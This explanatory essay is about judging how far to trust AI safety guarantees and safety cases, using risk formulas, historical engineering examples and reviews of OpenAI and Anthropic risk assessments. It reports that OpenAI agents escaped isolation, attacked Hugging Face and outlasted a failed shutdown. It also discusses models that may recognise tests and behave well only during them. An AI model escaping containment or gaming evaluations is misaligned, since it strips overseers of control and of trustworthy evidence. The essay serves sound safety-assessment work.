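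OpenAI said it would end its September pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It also added blocks in two independent layers. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with further alignment work. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

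These conditions are sensible but narrow, because they mostly concern the gap that OpenAI had already found. The company had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke out of isolation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It then strengthened its isolation and monitoring, but the September breach came about a month after it announced those changes, so closing one gap had not shown that there were no others. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

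A stronger case for restarting would also answer these questions:

- Which other systems rely on the assumption that failed?
- Did the alarm, the halt and the fallback work, and have engineers tested the repairs to any that did not?
- If the same assumption failed again tomorrow, what would limit the damage?
- Who outside the project has checked the answers?

The second question matters particularly for OpenAI because its automatic shutdown had failed along with the isolation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company says it is working towards full safety cases and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

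Restarting in stages limits the damage if the answers are wrong. After the July breach, OpenAI cleared its research jobs one at a time and kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. But a small restart cannot reveal a problem that appears only at full size. If the operator of the invented fleet brought back 80 of its 800 cars during a blackout, the cars would send 20 requests a minute, which the staff would answer easily. To find out whether the full fleet could return, the operator would have to send the staff 200 simulated requests a minute and measure how long they took to answer.

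## Judging how much confidence the guarantee deserves

A developer who wants to restart a system or release a new one usually argues that it is safe enough. Whoever decides whether to approve the request needs to know the overall chance that the system will fail. A guarantee provides only part of that figure, because it covers only the case in which its assumptions hold.

### The two parts of the risk

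If A means that all the assumptions hold, then

P(failure) = P(failure if A holds) × P(A holds) + P(failure if A does not hold) × P(A does not hold)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million while the assumptions hold. A reviewer is 99 percent confident in the assumptions and thinks the system would fail 10 percent of the time without them. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

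or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the proof. A better proof would barely lower this total. Raising confidence in the assumptions to 99.9 percent would cut the total to about 1 in 10,000, and so would a fallback that reduced the chance of failure without them to 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, whose stated failure probability δ assumes that the true theory is on the list.

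*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning can matter far more than a tiny stated risk. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the true risk is just over one in a million. Similarly, a report that concludes a catastrophe is impossible has shown this only if its argument is sound.

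Flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat retraction rates as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many such flaws never lead to a retraction.

Doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk instead of raising it. This is unlikely when the stated risk is one in a billion, because almost any other estimate would be higher. If the stated risk is 10 percent, a small chance of a flaw changes the estimate little in either direction.

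### Flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the background theory, those in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and those in the calculations. If errors in the calculations are independent of the rest,

P(the argument is sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

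If the theory is 99.9 percent likely to be sound, the model 99 percent and the calculations 98 percent, the chance of a flaw is about 3 percent. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof, could remove nearly all the doubt about the calculations and lower that chance to about 1.1 percent. It cannot lower the chance further because it takes the theory and the model as given.

The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

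A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had a subtler flaw, because it stated a risk far smaller than its own chance of containing an error. Some people feared that the collisions would create a form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the stated risk.

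Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than this type of argument assumes, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion was therefore probably right even though the argument for it was flawed, and a reviewer should judge the conclusion and the argument separately.

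### How assumption failures accumulate

The chance that an assumption fails also depends on how long the system runs. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI HARNESS*, study the software between an AI agent and its tools, which decides how to carry out each action the agent proposes. They prove that the agent stays in a safe region as long as its proposals, the sensor readings, the permissions and the disturbances all stay within assumed sets. If the chance that any of these assumptions fails at step t is at most εₜ, whatever has happened before, then over H steps

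P(the system leaves the safe region) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are not independent. If an assumption fails with probability at most 1 in 100,000 per step, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is at most 10 percent. An agent that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. After about 28 hours the sum reaches 1 and no longer gives a useful limit on the chance of failure.

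The value of ε needs good evidence. Zhong and Zhu warn against setting it equal to the failure frequency in one finite experiment, and their own 450 runs of the full system illustrate why. In 428 runs, the model's proposals stayed within the assumed set and no safety violation occurred. In the other 22, about 5 percent, a proposal fell outside the set, so the guarantee did not apply. Even the 428 runs without a violation show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate in such runs is below about 0.7 percent.

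Zhong and Zhu also warn that a failure mode omitted from the model does not automatically have a known probability per step. Suppose the designers of an agent assume that deleting a folder affects only that folder, but the tool also follows shortcuts and deletes the files they lead to. This happens every time the agent deletes a folder that contains a shortcut, not at random once in 100,000 steps, and nobody can estimate how often that will be until someone discovers the fault. Zhong and Zhu call such an omission a specification failure.

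A reviewer can keep the two kinds of doubt apart by writing

P(the guarantee does not apply) ≤ P(the model omits something important) + H × ε

If the first term is 1 percent and ε is 1 in 100,000, random failures add 0.1 percentage points over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000. Shorter runs reduce the second term but not the first, because a gap in the model can cause harm on the first step. Nora Ammann's suggestion to verify a system for a short period at a time therefore helps mainly with failures that accumulate.

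### If the confidence is only a guess

The 99 percent is itself a guess. It doesn't follow from any theorem, and a reviewer who chose 90 percent instead would get a total ten times as high.

One reply is to use conservative figures and check whether they would change the decision. The table gives the total risk when a proof limits the probability of failure to one in a million while its assumptions hold.

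| Confidence in the assumptions | System always fails without them | Fails 10 percent of the time | Fails 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 |

Even the most favourable combination gives a risk 11 times the figure in the proof. If the risk is acceptable in every plausible cell, or too high in every one, the reviewer doesn't need to know which cell is right. Bloomfield and Rushby mention similar methods, which combine doubts about the parts of a safety case by assuming the worst.

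Reviewers can also work backwards from the risk they would accept. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was that it would create a black hole that consumed the Earth. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

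They did praise how physicists had built the case. The physicists first argued that any black holes would quickly decay. They then argued that, if black holes did not decay, cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones inside dense stars, yet astronomers can see that these stars have survived. As with layers of protection, the second argument adds much less if it shares a flaw with the first.

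Another reply to the objection is to try to defeat the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term defeater for a stated doubt about any part of a safety case. The case is finished only when its developers have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a remaining risk. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest that one team of experts assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other in repeated rounds.

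Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to ask whether evidence for a claim would support the opposite claim too. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent confident that a model is safe, and safe models pass a set of tests 95 percent of the time. If unsafe models pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to about 99 percent. If unsafe models can recognise the tests and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 90.5 percent.

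Some experts decline to state a probability. The physicists' paper on black holes concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" without giving one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. At that level, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

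Declining to estimate the chance of failure is more honest than giving a number nobody can defend, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If releasing a system is worth $1 billion and a failure would cost $1 trillion, the release makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. Anyone who approves it is acting as if that were true. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, argues that decision-makers have to use rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. A reviewer who can't get an estimate from a developer can still calculate how low the chance of failure would have to be to justify the release.

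The two-part formula could itself be the wrong way to treat a safety report. Ord and colleagues accept this and apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that reviewers should believe the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that they should believe one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

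### Critiques of AI safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance can go wrong in three main ways. It may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. The second problem matters most for judging confidence. Engineers rarely understand in detail how a machine-learned system works, so they rely on random tests, simulated attacks and robustness checks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They think engineers need theories for predicting how a system will behave in use from test results.

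Bloomfield and Rushby think an argument based on a basic fact about the design is stronger than one based on probabilities. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. That argument is much more convincing than a calculation that a core with enough material would probably never reach a dangerous arrangement. Similarly, an AI developer can argue that an agent cannot transfer money through a payment system it has no access to. That claim is easier to check than a claim that the agent would choose not to transfer money.

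Researchers justify safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, partly by pointing to the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this justification fails if AI developers use the name without the methods. A traditional safety case starts at the beginning of development and continues until the system is retired. Frontier safety cases mostly argue, once a model is ready for release, that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the evidence.

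Feakins and colleagues also object to diagrams that attach evidence directly to a claim, such as that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A developer making that argument would have to state that the tests resemble actual use, so leaving out the argument hides this assumption.

The critique is persuasive about AI, but traditional safety cases are less well proven than it implies. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) favour the method in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, but acknowledge critics' point that there is no robust evidence of its effectiveness. Industries have adopted it largely because it seems sensible. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Even an AI developer who copied the aviation industry's methods exactly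 would lack that industry's decades of experience with similar machines.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make a blunter charge. They wrote it for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though it represents only their own views. They examined frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none had a process for estimating probabilities. The frameworks mostly listed foreseeable dangers and explained how to handle them, which implies that the risk from everything else is acceptably low. Collman and colleagues think a framework should estimate

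- the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability,
- the chance that it fails to detect one,
- the chance that it cannot provide adequate protection, and
- the risk that remains after all protections are in place.

They also criticise companies for treating test results as facts about a model. A test shows the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to make the model do more, but several frameworks treated the result as the most it could do.

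Those frameworks are now old, and developers have since published much longer risk assessments. But it is still fair to ask developers to estimate the unlisted risks, because the two-part formula requires that estimate. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would be alarming, which is plausible but a guess about motives. A number can also create unreasonable confidence, so a company that publishes one should explain how it reached the number and how wrong it could be.

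### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an assessment. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and bases its argument on eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

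Some invented figures show how these claims fit together. Suppose the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 5 percent, safeguards would fail to contain it 40 percent of the time, and an uncontained model would be capable enough to cause a catastrophe 1 percent of the time. The risk is then

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

If a later model were capable enough half the time, the risk would rise to 1 in 100, even with the same safeguards and the same chance of misalignment.

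Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

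Of the invented figures, the reviewers relied mainly on the 1 percent, which is also the most likely to change because capabilities are growing quickly. Their agreement therefore applies to the models the report covered and gives little reassurance about the next ones. Recording only the verdict "low" would lose this information.

Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. It considers each argument enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This conclusion is reasonable if the arguments have separate weaknesses. But if models recognise tests and behave well during them, both the assessment and the experience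 with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help guard against chemical and biological misuse. A protection can be missing for most of a year without the developer knowing, which is a good reason not to set the chance of a failed assumption close to zero.

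METR's reviews of the risk that AI will automate research and development were similarly divided. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

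Reviewers also need enough access and independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

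### Questions for any bounded guarantee

A reviewer can ask the same questions of a theorem and of a developer's argument in prose:

1. What does the guarantee promise, for which version of the system, in what use and until what date?
2. Which assumptions does it need, and who has looked for ones that are missing from the list?
3. How did the designers choose each bound, and what evidence would make them change it?
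4. How likely is each assumption to fail over the whole period of use, and where does that figure come from?
5. What happens just past each bound, and how far away is the nearest cliff edge?
6. Could one event break several assumptions, or one mistake undermine several of the supporting arguments?
7. If an assumption failed today, who would notice, how soon, and what could they safely do?
8. Would the evidence look any different if the system were unsafe?
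9. Who has tried to defeat the argument, what were they allowed to see, and could the developer block or edit their findings?
10. What is the total risk, including the risk if the assumptions fail, and how high would it have to be for the developer to stop?
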